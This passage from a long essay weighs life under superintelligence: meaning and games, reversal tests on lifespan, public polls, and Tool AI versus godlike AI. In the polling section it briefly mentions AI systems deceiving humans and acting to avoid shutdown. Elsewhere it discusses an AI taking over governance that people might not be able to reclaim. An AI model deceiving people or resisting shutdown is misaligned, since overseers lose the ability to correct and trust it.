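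An AI could make people feel that their lives were meaningful. Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs. Peer has made hundreds of thousands of them and is never bored, but his life is still boring. Anyone who finds such a life horrible must think that a life can be poor in ways the person living it doesn't notice. Nagel relied on the same idea when he argued that death harms people even though they never feel the loss.

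### Games that are no longer uncertain

Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would survive. Suppose scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in five years. The competition would mostly test who followed the programme most faithfully, and someone who missed a session for her mother's funeral would lose her chance of winning. If people had artificial bodies, the person with the best-built body would win.

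Computer predictions are a bigger problem for weightlifting than for football, where a gust of wind can change the result. A computer that gave one side a 78.6 percent chance of winning would leave spectators about as much uncertainty as bookmakers do now. People who play for pleasure also don't need to win, or even to be any good. Amateur pianists practise even though they know they will never play like Martha Argerich.

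A climber may want real danger as well as an uncertain result, but she can't risk her life as climbers do now if an AI will lift her out of any crevasse. The review praises Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without the AI's protection, where people could die from a fall. It also raises the problem of a dying climber who shouts that she regrets her choice. Ignoring her would be cruel, but if everyone knew that a rescuer would come, the zone would not be very dangerous.

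The review points out that someone would have to decide whether such zones were legal. Politics might therefore outlast most other work. People can disagree about which risks to allow even after machines have settled the factual questions, and people who care about governing themselves have a reason to make those decisions rather than leave them to machines.

### Danaher's virtual utopia

John Danaher is more enthusiastic about a life of games. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people should withdraw from work into such a life, because work is structurally bad and technology is making it worse. He thinks replacing people's wages would not be enough, since many also get their sense of purpose from their jobs.

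John Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) compares two ways people could live once machines can do their work. In the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to keep up with them. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because people would depend too much on technology and would still have to work. He also thinks life would be meaningless if nobody ever died, which would give him reason to hesitate over a cure for ageing. He prefers the virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits in worlds they have made.

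This resembles Nozick's tank, except that it leaves people with choices to make. Nozick said that a person in the tank would probably make none. Someone who plays chess online makes real choices against a real opponent and can get better at the game. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* reports that Danaher expects his utopia to protect human agency and keep a meaningful connection with the world outside it.

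Danaher's utopia deals better with the fear of having nothing to do than with the fear of losing control. He worries that machines turn people into "passive recipients of well-being", but his utopia addresses this only inside the games. A woman might lead a thousand players to victory and go home to a town where an AI decides everything. She would be active for most of the day but have no more say over the town's water than the people in Bostrom's contented blob.

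### Go and chess players

Philosophers can only guess what people would do in a solved world, but some people have already seen machines overtake them. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat.

Most professional Go players kept playing, and they improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose markedly after AI surpassed human players. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than before. Chess has thrived too since a computer beat the world champion,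 Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By the end of 2022, the website Chess.com had 100 million members.

These cases resemble a solved world in that any player could get a better move from her phone, and most choose not to, though chess sites have to ban some who do. The resemblance is otherwise poor. Nobody ever needed a good Go move for any practical purpose, so the machines didn't make players less useful. The players also still had rent to pay, fans to please and human rivals to beat. Their experience supports Suits's view of games, but a doctor whose patients no longer need her has lost a usefulness that Go players never had. Lee's retirement suggests that people who care most about being the best may suffer even in games.

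### Lottery winners, the unemployed and the retired

Lottery winners show what happens when people suddenly need to work less. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 American winners were not significantly happier than 22 other people, but their study was too small to detect a modest difference. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed a much larger sample of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect didn't fade. It was small, about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000, and the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still.

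But the winners had kept working. A related Swedish study by Cesarini and colleagues in 2017 found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 percent of the prize. Someone who won $1 million would earn about $10,000 less a year, so she might shorten her hours or retire somewhat early. The lottery studies show that money doesn't ruin most people's lives, but they can't show how people live when nobody wants their work.

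Unemployment is closer to that condition, and the results are much worse. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for up to 15 years. People became much less satisfied with their lives when they lost their jobs, and on average they did not fully recover even after finding new ones. Free time alone didn't help in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and other researchers found that villagers borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans.

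But the unemployed are usually poor, anxious about money and ashamed of being out of work in a society that expects them to have a job. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), a study of retirement in Germany, helps to separate these causes. It found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, while the satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, so their daily lives need not have changed much. The paper concluded that retirement relieved them of the expectation that they should be working.

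This is the most encouraging evidence for a world without work. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a norm, it should shrink when nobody works or is expected to. The comparison has limits, because retired people can look back on decades of being useful, and many still look after grandchildren or a sick spouse. No study has followed anyone like a twenty-year-old woman in a solved world, who would never have had a career and might live for several more centuries.

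### Mathematicians

Mathematicians may be a better test than Go players, because they produce results that other people use. In January 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, reported that an AI had solved a problem Paul Erdős left open, more or less on its own. Tao was more interested in how quickly AI could now write and rewrite an explanation of the proof.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which they couldn't learn from the computer's work. He thought their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about whether it was true.

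Thurston had also seen what can happen when one mind is much faster than the rest. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advise students to avoid it, because they thought he would leave little to prove. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his ways of thinking, and many people joined him.

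His colleagues could turn to other work, but mathematicians might not be able to if an AI were faster at everything. Those who want above all to be first to prove a theorem would lose that chance. Those who want to understand would have more to study than ever, and in one sense nobody can understand a proof for someone else. In Bostrom's solved world, though, an AI could put that understanding directly into a mathematician's brain. She could refuse and spend a year working through the proof, but Suits would say she was playing a game.

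## Whether the preference for human limits is a bias

A mathematician who spends a year on a proof that an AI could put straight into her brain may be protecting something valuable, or she may just prefer to do mathematics the way people always have. Anyone who defends human limits may likewise be favoring what is familiar, because everyone who has thought about death and error has had to live with both.

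Psychologists have found that people tend to favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test*, by the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), describes an experiment in which some students received a mug and others a bar of Swiss chocolate. All could then swap, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Since the items were assigned at random, about half should have wanted to swap.

In another study, electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one.

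Preferring what one already has isn't always a mistake. Bostrom and Ord accept that a student who keeps her mug because she has grown fond of it need not be irrational. They use "status quo bias" only for cases where someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it is the present state of things.

### The reversal test

If someone thinks it would be bad, on the whole, to have more of something, Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good to have less of it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it, and she has to explain why. If she can't, status quo bias is a likely source of her opinion.

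Something like intelligence can vary over a wide range, and only a few points in that range can be local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a surprising coincidence if people were already at one of them. The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. It covers only the consequences of a change, so someone could pass or fail it and still think that altering people without their consent is wrong.

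Applied to lifespan, the question is whether people would be better off dying at 40 than at 80, and hardly any defender of mortality thinks they would. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body chaired by Leon Kass, asked whether people had already extended life too far and should undo some of the last century's gains. The council said it would not favour this, but it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there. It still needed an argument against living to 120 that would not also support dying at 60.

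The argument from newcomers seems to have the same problem. If people in a steady population of eight billion died at 40 instead of 80, there would be 200 million births a year instead of 100 million, and half of all people would be under 20. A defender of mortality can answer that newcomers are not the only good, and that dying at 40 would sacrifice too much else. This is a reasonable answer, because when two goods conflict, the best lifespan can lie somewhere between the extremes. But it gives no reason to think that the best lifespan is near 80 rather than 60 or 200.

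The test is less decisive about very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote. Someone who thinks that 40 years is too short and 1,000 too long doesn't have to believe that the current lifespan happens to be the best one, since the best could be anywhere in between. She should probably be willing to try 100, though. The test therefore works well against people who would refuse a few more decades, but rather badly against those who would refuse only the centuries after that.

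### Fewer mistakes or fewer decisions

Suppose a radiologist misreads one scan in twenty. Nobody wants her to misread one in ten, so anyone who would also object to her misreading only one in a hundred has to explain why one in twenty is better than either, and it is hard to imagine how they could.

Few defenders of fallibility would try to explain why the current amount of human error is best. Mill wanted people to discover and correct their mistakes, but he thought they should keep the authority to run their own lives even when they chose badly. Applying Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to his view therefore means varying the share of decisions that people make for themselves. Someone who doesn't want an AI to take over more decisions may also think that employers, officials and recommendation algorithms already make too many. She passes the test because she wants a change in the opposite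 direction. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel may pass for a similar reason, since he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

Someone who is content with how decisions are now divided between people and software, and would object to any change, has to explain why the present division is right. Many people who say they value human control are probably in this position. They let software choose their route to work but would be horrified if it chose their government. They can defend that difference, because a route matters less to them. If they would also object to every small step in between, their objection is more likely to come from habit than from how much each decision matters.

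### Poison in the water

People who fail the reversal test may reply that change is disruptive or risky, so it is wiser to keep the present amount even if it is not the best. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test partly to address this reply.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. It seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will gradually become cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to keep that from happening. But if people should accept the higher intelligence then, there is a strong reason to think they should have accepted it without the accident.

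The same story can be told about ageing. Suppose a pollutant makes people age faster, so that those who would have died at 80 will die at 60. A permanent treatment slows their ageing enough to restore a lifespan of 80. Decades later the pollutant disappears, and people who have had the treatment can expect to live to about 107 (80 × 80/60). Bostrom and Ord suggest heavy smoking as a way to return to the old lifespan. Smoking is unpleasant in other ways, so suppose instead that a pill would bring death forward to 80 with no other unpleasant effects. Hardly anyone would think people ought to take it.

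This test is stronger than the simple one because anyone who rejects the pill has already taken the difficulties of change into account. People who live to 107 after the pollution clears will need new pensions and longer careers, just as they would if they had taken the treatment in an unpolluted world.

Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of such accidents, each followed by a treatment and a recovery. Nine rounds of the pollution story would raise the lifespan from 80 to about 1,065. Someone who thinks a thousand years is too long would have to name the round at which people should start taking the pill. She may not be able to, but that doesn't prove her wrong. A dinner for three hundred can be worse than a dinner for eight even if the host, adding one guest at a time, can't identify the guest who ruined it.

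The preference for self-government holds up much better under this test. Suppose a long war leaves a country's politicians so exhausted that they govern badly, and voters put an AI in charge to keep decisions as good as they were before. When the war ends and people recover, the AI will no longer face wartime problems and will govern better than they ever did. Many people would still want to take power back, and that wouldn't be absurd. The Romans likewise expected a dictator to resign when the emergency was over. Someone who cares only about results would leave the AI in charge. She and her opponents disagree about the value of self-government, and the test gives her no evidence that they are confused.

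### Which replies answer the test

One could reply that evolution has already found the best value. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body, since a heart of the wrong size would have killed its owner in any period. Lifespan is different because natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, not necessarily those that give them a good life, and it has little effect on what happens to people long after they have had children.

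The disruption of changing is a better reason to keep human limits, but it doesn't show that those limits are good. Bostrom and Ord's example is the American refusal to adopt the metric system, even though few people defend US customary units as the better way to measure things. Long lives would upset pensions, prison sentences and perhaps marriage. Someone who objects to them only for this reason accepts that people who had always lived to 150 would be better off than people are now. The disruption would also come mainly at the start, while every later generation would benefit. Disruption might still outweigh a trivial benefit. If everyone could be four inches taller, for instance, buildings and clothes would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much.

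People who appeal to risk make the same concession, since a man who would take the cure if he were sure of its effects doesn't think that dying at 80 is good for him. Bostrom and Ord add that unknown effects can be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people, with no way to foresee poetry or humour. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts only the unknown harms, but it also matters whether a bad result can be undone. People who regretted medical immortality could stop the treatment, but if they gave an AI power over everything, they might be unable to take it back.

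The best answer to the test is that many goods depend on a settled way of life. People have built careers, families and inheritance around lives of seventy or eighty years, so these might well work worse if lives were much shorter or much longer. But people did not choose that lifespan, and they could presumably build other arrangements around a different one. Retirement, for example, became a long stage of ordinary life only fairly recently. If the new arrangements would eventually be as good as the old ones, this reply concerns only the losses during the transition. It answers the test only if something valuable needs lives of about the present length and nothing equally good could replace it.

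Cohen's conservatism, which holds that people have a reason to keep valuable things because they already exist, offers a different answer to the charge of bias. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference, and Cohen denies that preferring what exists is inappropriate. But people who had always lived to 300 would have just as good a reason to keep their lifespan as we have to keep ours, and neither society could claim that its lifespan was better. Cohen's view therefore supports wanting to keep human limits, but not the claim that a future with those limits is better than one without them.

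### Sour grapes

Even someone who passes both tests may have come to her view for a bad reason. In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preference, which means coming to like what one cannot escape, or to stop wanting what one cannot have. The person doesn't notice the change, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains herself to want less.

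Adaptation can hide serious harm. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows were no healthier, but Sen thought they had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw their condition as something to complain about.

Mortality is an obvious candidate for this kind of adaptation. Nobody has ever been able to escape ageing, and people who resented it all their lives would have been miserable to no purpose. They would have had good reason to find something to like in it, whether or not there was anything to like. The preference for a mortal life would be more credible if people kept it after gaining the means to escape ageing, which no one has yet had.

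Still, a view can be correct even if people came to it by adapting. Someone who has to move to a cold country may discover that she really likes snow. People with disabilities who report good lives may likewise have found goods that others overlook, and it would be arrogant to dismiss their reports as mere adaptation. The possibility that people have adapted is a reason to look for other evidence about whether their view is correct.

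The idea that people come to like what they can't escape is also a much less plausible explanation of why they want to govern themselves. For most of history, most people lived under rulers they had not chosen. If the idea were right, they would have liked being ruled. Some did, but many others risked their lives to win the vote.

### The fear of death

Terror management theory is a more ambitious attempt to explain what people believe about death. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to the theory, people know they will die and would be terrified if they thought about it clearly. They control the terror by believing they belong to something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. A person might also control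 it by praising mortality, since death is less frightening if it gives life its meaning.

The theory predicts that people who have just thought about their own death will defend their values more strongly. An early experiment, published in 1989, seemed to confirm this. Twenty-two municipal judges in Tucson set bail for an imaginary woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. In a 2010 review, Brian Burke and two colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a fairly large effect on average.

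Later attempts to repeat such results have had little success. In Many Labs 4, Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a 1994 study in which American students who had thought about death became more favourable to an author who praised the United States and less favourable to one who criticised it. They analysed data from 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories and found no such effect, whether or not the laboratories had used advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory, including Pyszczynski, objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that an effect appeared among the laboratories that had both met their recruitment targets and used the advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data in many ways and found evidence against the effect.

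Becker's general idea that people hold some beliefs for comfort could still be true. But the experiments no longer give much reason to think that people who defend mortality do so to manage their fear of death.

Fear of death also explains people's hopes for AI at least as well as it explains the preference for human limits. Terror management theorists have always counted the hope of literally living on, in heaven or otherwise, among the beliefs that ease this fear, and the belief that a machine will end ageing in time to save the believer would ease it very well. Fear could lead a person either to praise death or to expect a cure for it, so the fear alone gives no reason to trust either side less.

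The two sides may be wrong about different things, though. Fear can make someone overestimate the chance that an AI will cure her before she dies. That is a mistake about facts, and it doesn't make her wrong to want the cure. If death would deprive her of good years, her fear is a fairly reasonable response to something bad. Similarly, someone who consoles himself with the thought that death gives life meaning may be right that it does. People still have to examine his reasons to find out.

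### Living to 120

Surveys can show whether people's wishes follow what is normal, though not who is right about death. For the best-known survey, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), interviewers asked 2,012 American adults by telephone whether they would want medical treatments that would "slow the aging process" and let the average person live to at least 120. Thirty-eight percent said yes and 56 percent said no, but 68 percent thought most other people would want the treatments.

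When asked how long they would like to live, people gave a median answer of 90, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time. Only 9 percent named an age above 100. These answers look like status quo bias, since people seem to have taken the normal lifespan and added a little. They could also reflect what people know about being 100. The question about treatments included no guarantee of good health, and someone who pictures thirty extra years in a nursing home has a good reason to refuse treatment. More than half of the respondents had never heard of the idea of such treatments before the call, so many were giving a first reaction.

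Two-thirds also expected that only the wealthy would get the treatments, and the same share thought longer lives would strain natural resources. Fifty-one percent thought the treatments would be bad for society, while 41 percent thought they would be good. Belief in God and attendance at religious services made little or no difference to people's answers, which is a little surprising if people accept death because they have faith in an afterlife.

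Newer studies suggest that health matters a great deal. Yael Donner and colleagues (2016) asked about 1,000 Americans how long they wanted to live. About 74 percent wanted to reach 120 or more if they were guaranteed good health, compared with 57 percent without that guarantee. Even the lower figure is well above Pew's 38 percent, which shows that the results depend heavily on who is asked and how. Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey (2021) asked about 900 American adults whether they would take a treatment that extended life indefinitely. A third said yes, 42 percent said no, and a quarter were unsure.

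A promise of health changes people's answers more than we would expect if they were only attached to the lifespan they are used to. Much of what looks like acceptance of death may be dislike of frailty in old age, which the cure would remove. But the share who still refuse is too large to dismiss, and some of them may feel that a life should end.

### Patients over eighty

Bostrom cites a study of very old patients against the full cup view, which holds that years far beyond seventy add little to a life. For *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998), Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients at four American hospitals and asked them to compare a year in their present health with a shorter time in excellent health. On average, patients thought a year in their present health was worth 9.7 months in excellent health. Although only 30.7 percent called their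 present quality of life excellent or very good, 68.6 percent would give up no more than one month of the twelve.

Their families often misjudged them. The study included about 300 people who might have to make decisions for the patients, and the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that most were spouses or adult children. On average they overestimated how much time the patients would give up, and a fifth were wrong by three months or more. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time.

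This is good evidence against the assumption that life has little value to a sick woman of 85, but weaker evidence that she would like to live to 200. The researchers asked about trading time for health within a single year, and someone may want to keep the next eleven months without wanting another century. The study also left out patients too ill or confused to be interviewed. Preferences varied widely, and 6 percent would have traded a year in their current health for two weeks or less in excellent health.

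Other old people have been more willing to trade time for better health. In *Trading years for perfect health*, Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010) analysed answers from a national sample of older Americans, who thought ten years in imperfect health were worth 6.86 years in perfect health. They would therefore give up about 31 percent of their time, compared with 19 percent in the hospital study. This may be because people give up years at the end of a decade more easily than months of the coming year.

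*What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* tries to explain such answers with terror management theory. It cites studies at five research centres in which people who cared more about prolonging life gave up fewer years for health, a result anyone would expect even without the theory.

### Polls on superintelligence

Most polls on advanced AI concern danger and regulation. The most relevant one accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that scientists, celebrities, policymakers and religious leaders signed the letter, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. The letter also requires "strong public buy-in" before the ban ends, so its signatories could oppose a superintelligence that scientists had agreed was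 safe if the public didn't want it.

The 64 percent figure that Samuel cites comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", which would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, improve itself and coordinate global systems better than human institutions do. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

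The firm then asked whether various benefits were good reasons to develop such an AI and whether various risks were good reasons not to. Of those surveyed, 58 percent said "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop it, and 22 percent said it was a bad one. Sixty-five percent said the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it, almost as many as said the same of human extinction. Since 58 and 65 add up to 123, at least 23 percent must have accepted both reasons.

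The results also varied with how much people knew about present AI systems, as measured by a quiz.

| Reason | Everyone | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To develop: ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Not to develop: replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Not to develop: changing human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |
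| Not to develop: possible human extinction | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |

People who knew more about AI were about as likely as others to want the cure, but they were much more worried about losing control over decisions. This suggests that the worry doesn't come from ignorance. However, the quiz tested whether people knew that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so some people may have scored higher because they were already suspicious of AI.

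The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the same poll. Only 5 percent wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Sixty-four percent wanted a delay or a permanent halt. In Bryson Gillette's results, 30 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves about 34 percent who would wait until it was safe and controllable.

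Two other polls are less direct. Elon University (2025) surveyed 1,005 American adults in July 2025 about how AI would affect twelve human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, over the next ten years. Respondents expected the effect on all twelve to be more negative than positive. This suggests that people worry about what AI will do to them even when nobody mentions extinction, but the question was about the spread of AI in general. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. A majority preferred measures to make AI safe to deploy over a ban or no rules.

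The pollsters don't seem to have asked people in any of these polls whether they would want a superintelligence that was certain to be safe. The closest evidence is the 30 percent who answered "never" when they could have chosen to wait for proof of safety. Some of them may object even to a safe superintelligence, while others may think that no proof could be trusted, and the poll did not separate these two groups. In a better poll, pollsters would describe an AI that everyone had good reason to trust, and ask separately whether people would accept its cure for ageing and whether they would let it make their decisions.

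## Whether these are the only two futures

Someone who wants a cure for ageing but would never let an AI run her country might hope to avoid choosing between these two futures. People could look for the cure with weaker AI and never build a godlike one, or they could build one and decline whatever help they didn't want. Weaker AI would leave decisions with fallible people, but if it worked, it would eventually end ageing too. Declining help would let people who value mortality keep it, but an AI could still overrule them.

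### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, set out a detailed plan for weaker AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: acting autonomously, handling almost any task, and being extremely capable. An auction bot, for example, acts on its own but can do little besides bid, and AlphaGo plays Go superbly but plays nothing else. Aguirre would allow systems with one of these properties and, with great care, systems with two, but he would ban systems with all three. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI in the essay's chapter *Engineering the future*.

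Under Aguirre's plan, people would make the key decisions. Where a system acted alone, its makers would have to estimate how likely it was to exceed its limits and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous machinery. Aguirre hopes that researchers, helped by AI, will one day prove mathematically that a person can always shut a given system down. Researchers can already prove such things about short programs, but he admits that doing it for AI is very ambitious.

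Aguirre expects people to lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there, because biologists and chemists could do a lot with better tools. He grants that immortality and the cure for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost."

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar proposal on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They want faster work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrow AI. They also want researchers to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer, which would probably rule out some of the general systems Aguirre would allow.

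For people who would die before the cures arrived, they recommend brain preservation. Technicians would stabilise a dying person's brain and store it until medicine could revive her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely revive her if her brain was in good condition. In a 2025 survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of about 40 percent for the chance of recovering long-term memories from a preserved brain's structure. That is a serious chance for someone who will otherwise die. But somebody would also have to keep her brain safe for decades or centuries and then build technology powerful enough to revive her, so her plan mostly postpones godlike AI, or something close to it, rather than avoiding it.

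### The price of waiting

Aguirre writes that if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards." This is reasonable for a short delay but not for a long one. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, a twenty-year delay would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, equal to roughly 15 percent of the people now alive.

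But only some of those deaths count against choosing Tool AI, namely the ones a superintelligence would have prevented and Tool AI would not. If the tools produced the same cures five years later, the count would be five years of deaths from the diseases in question. If they never ended ageing, it would be far greater.

Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would end ageing soon, though he thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He expects no rapid fall in death rates just before superintelligence, partly because new medicines must pass through long trials and then reach people all over the world. If anything, he expects death rates to rise in that period, because specialised AI could help people make new bioweapons or start a major war.

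But those delays would also hold up a superintelligence's medicines. If its cures took ten years to reach people, average remaining life in his simplest model would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100, which barely changes the risk worth taking. The delay matters more when comparing superintelligence with Tool AI, because if both must wait for the same trials, the superintelligence saves less time than its speed of thought suggests.

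Aguirre thinks people can probably manage Tool AI as long as it stays about as powerful as the leading systems were when he wrote. AI has advanced a good deal since then, and nobody knows whether tools at that earlier level could end ageing. More powerful tools would be more likely to succeed but harder to manage.

### What intelligence can't hurry

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, asks how much being smarter actually helps with a given task. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and once worked as a biologist. He imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and lists what would still slow them down:

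- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and experiments on people often take years.
- Data may be missing. Physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same measurements.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials and their own reluctance to change their habits.
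- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

Amodei still expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in the field, and he thinks clever people could have made many of them sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made. He also blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a large study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months.

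This is a good argument about diseases that kill quickly. Treatments for ageing are harder to test, because to confirm that one lets sixty-year-olds live to 120, researchers would have to watch them for sixty years. Amodei proposes finding reliable biomarkers, measurements in the body that would improve only if ageing itself had slowed. Researchers would still need to check those measurements against actual deaths. A man of eighty might reasonably take the treatment before they had finished, since he has little time to lose, but he wouldn't know whether it worked. Amodei guesses that lifespan will double to 150. He hopes this would give most people now alive enough time for further advances to arrive, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

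### Assistant or biologist

Amodei and Aguirre disagree about who would do the research. Amodei says AI can transform biology only by doing nearly everything biologists do, including choosing and directing experiments. Aguirre's answer to this sort of plan is that nobody needs "a million digital geniuses" when there are millions of human researchers to help.

Benjamin Jones's economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) makes the disagreement more precise. (He is not the Jones who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*.) The model treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Suppose a project needs equal amounts of thinking and laboratory work. If thinking became instant and free, the team would save half its time. It could also spend the money it saved on the laboratory work, which might then go twice as fast. In Jones's model the project would speed up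 fourfold, but no further, however clever the AI became, because the laboratory work would remain.

In his main example, machines already account for a third of research spending. If AI takes over a share *a* of the tasks that people now do, and all machines become infinitely good at their tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of:

1 / [(2/3) × (1 − a)]²

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
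|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These figures partly support both men. Tools that did half of a biologist's work could in principle deliver nearly the tenfold acceleration that Amodei forecasts, but only if they did it almost perfectly. The largest gains, however, come from handing the last tasks over to the tools, and people who insisted on approving every experiment would become the bottleneck.

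The table overstates the gains in medicine because it assumes that microscopes and centrifuges improve without limit along with the AI. If half of the spending on machines goes to equipment that doesn't improve, the formula gives about 18 times in the last row instead of 225. The model also assumes that extra money can always speed up the remaining work, but no amount of money makes a year-long trial finish in a month. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps only modest ones in drug development. His figure for the strength of bottlenecks comes from a study of human teams, so it may not hold for AI.

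### Pills that don't arrive

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a philosophy book, is more sceptical. It points out that problems like poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests. A superintelligence would need to find a plan that works, that people consider morally acceptable, and that they can afford to carry out in time, and such a plan may not exist.

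The chapter's doubts about what AI can do rest on sources from 2024 and earlier and are now outdated. Its point about cooperation still holds, but it applies less to medicine than to climate change, because a patient can take a heart pill without waiting for countries to sign a treaty.

Someone still has to get medicines to patients. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with drugs since the 1950s, but the World Health Organization estimates it killed about 1.25 million people in 2023. High blood pressure contributes to some ten million deaths a year. Cheap pills lower it, yet only about one in five adults with the condition has it under control. Amodei says people generally get new medicines once scientists have developed them. He may be thinking of rich countries, and even there many patients stop taking their pills.

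These deaths are a strong argument for spending more on clinics now, whatever anyone thinks about AI. New cures are still needed, because people would die of cancer, dementia and old age even if today's medicines were delivered perfectly.

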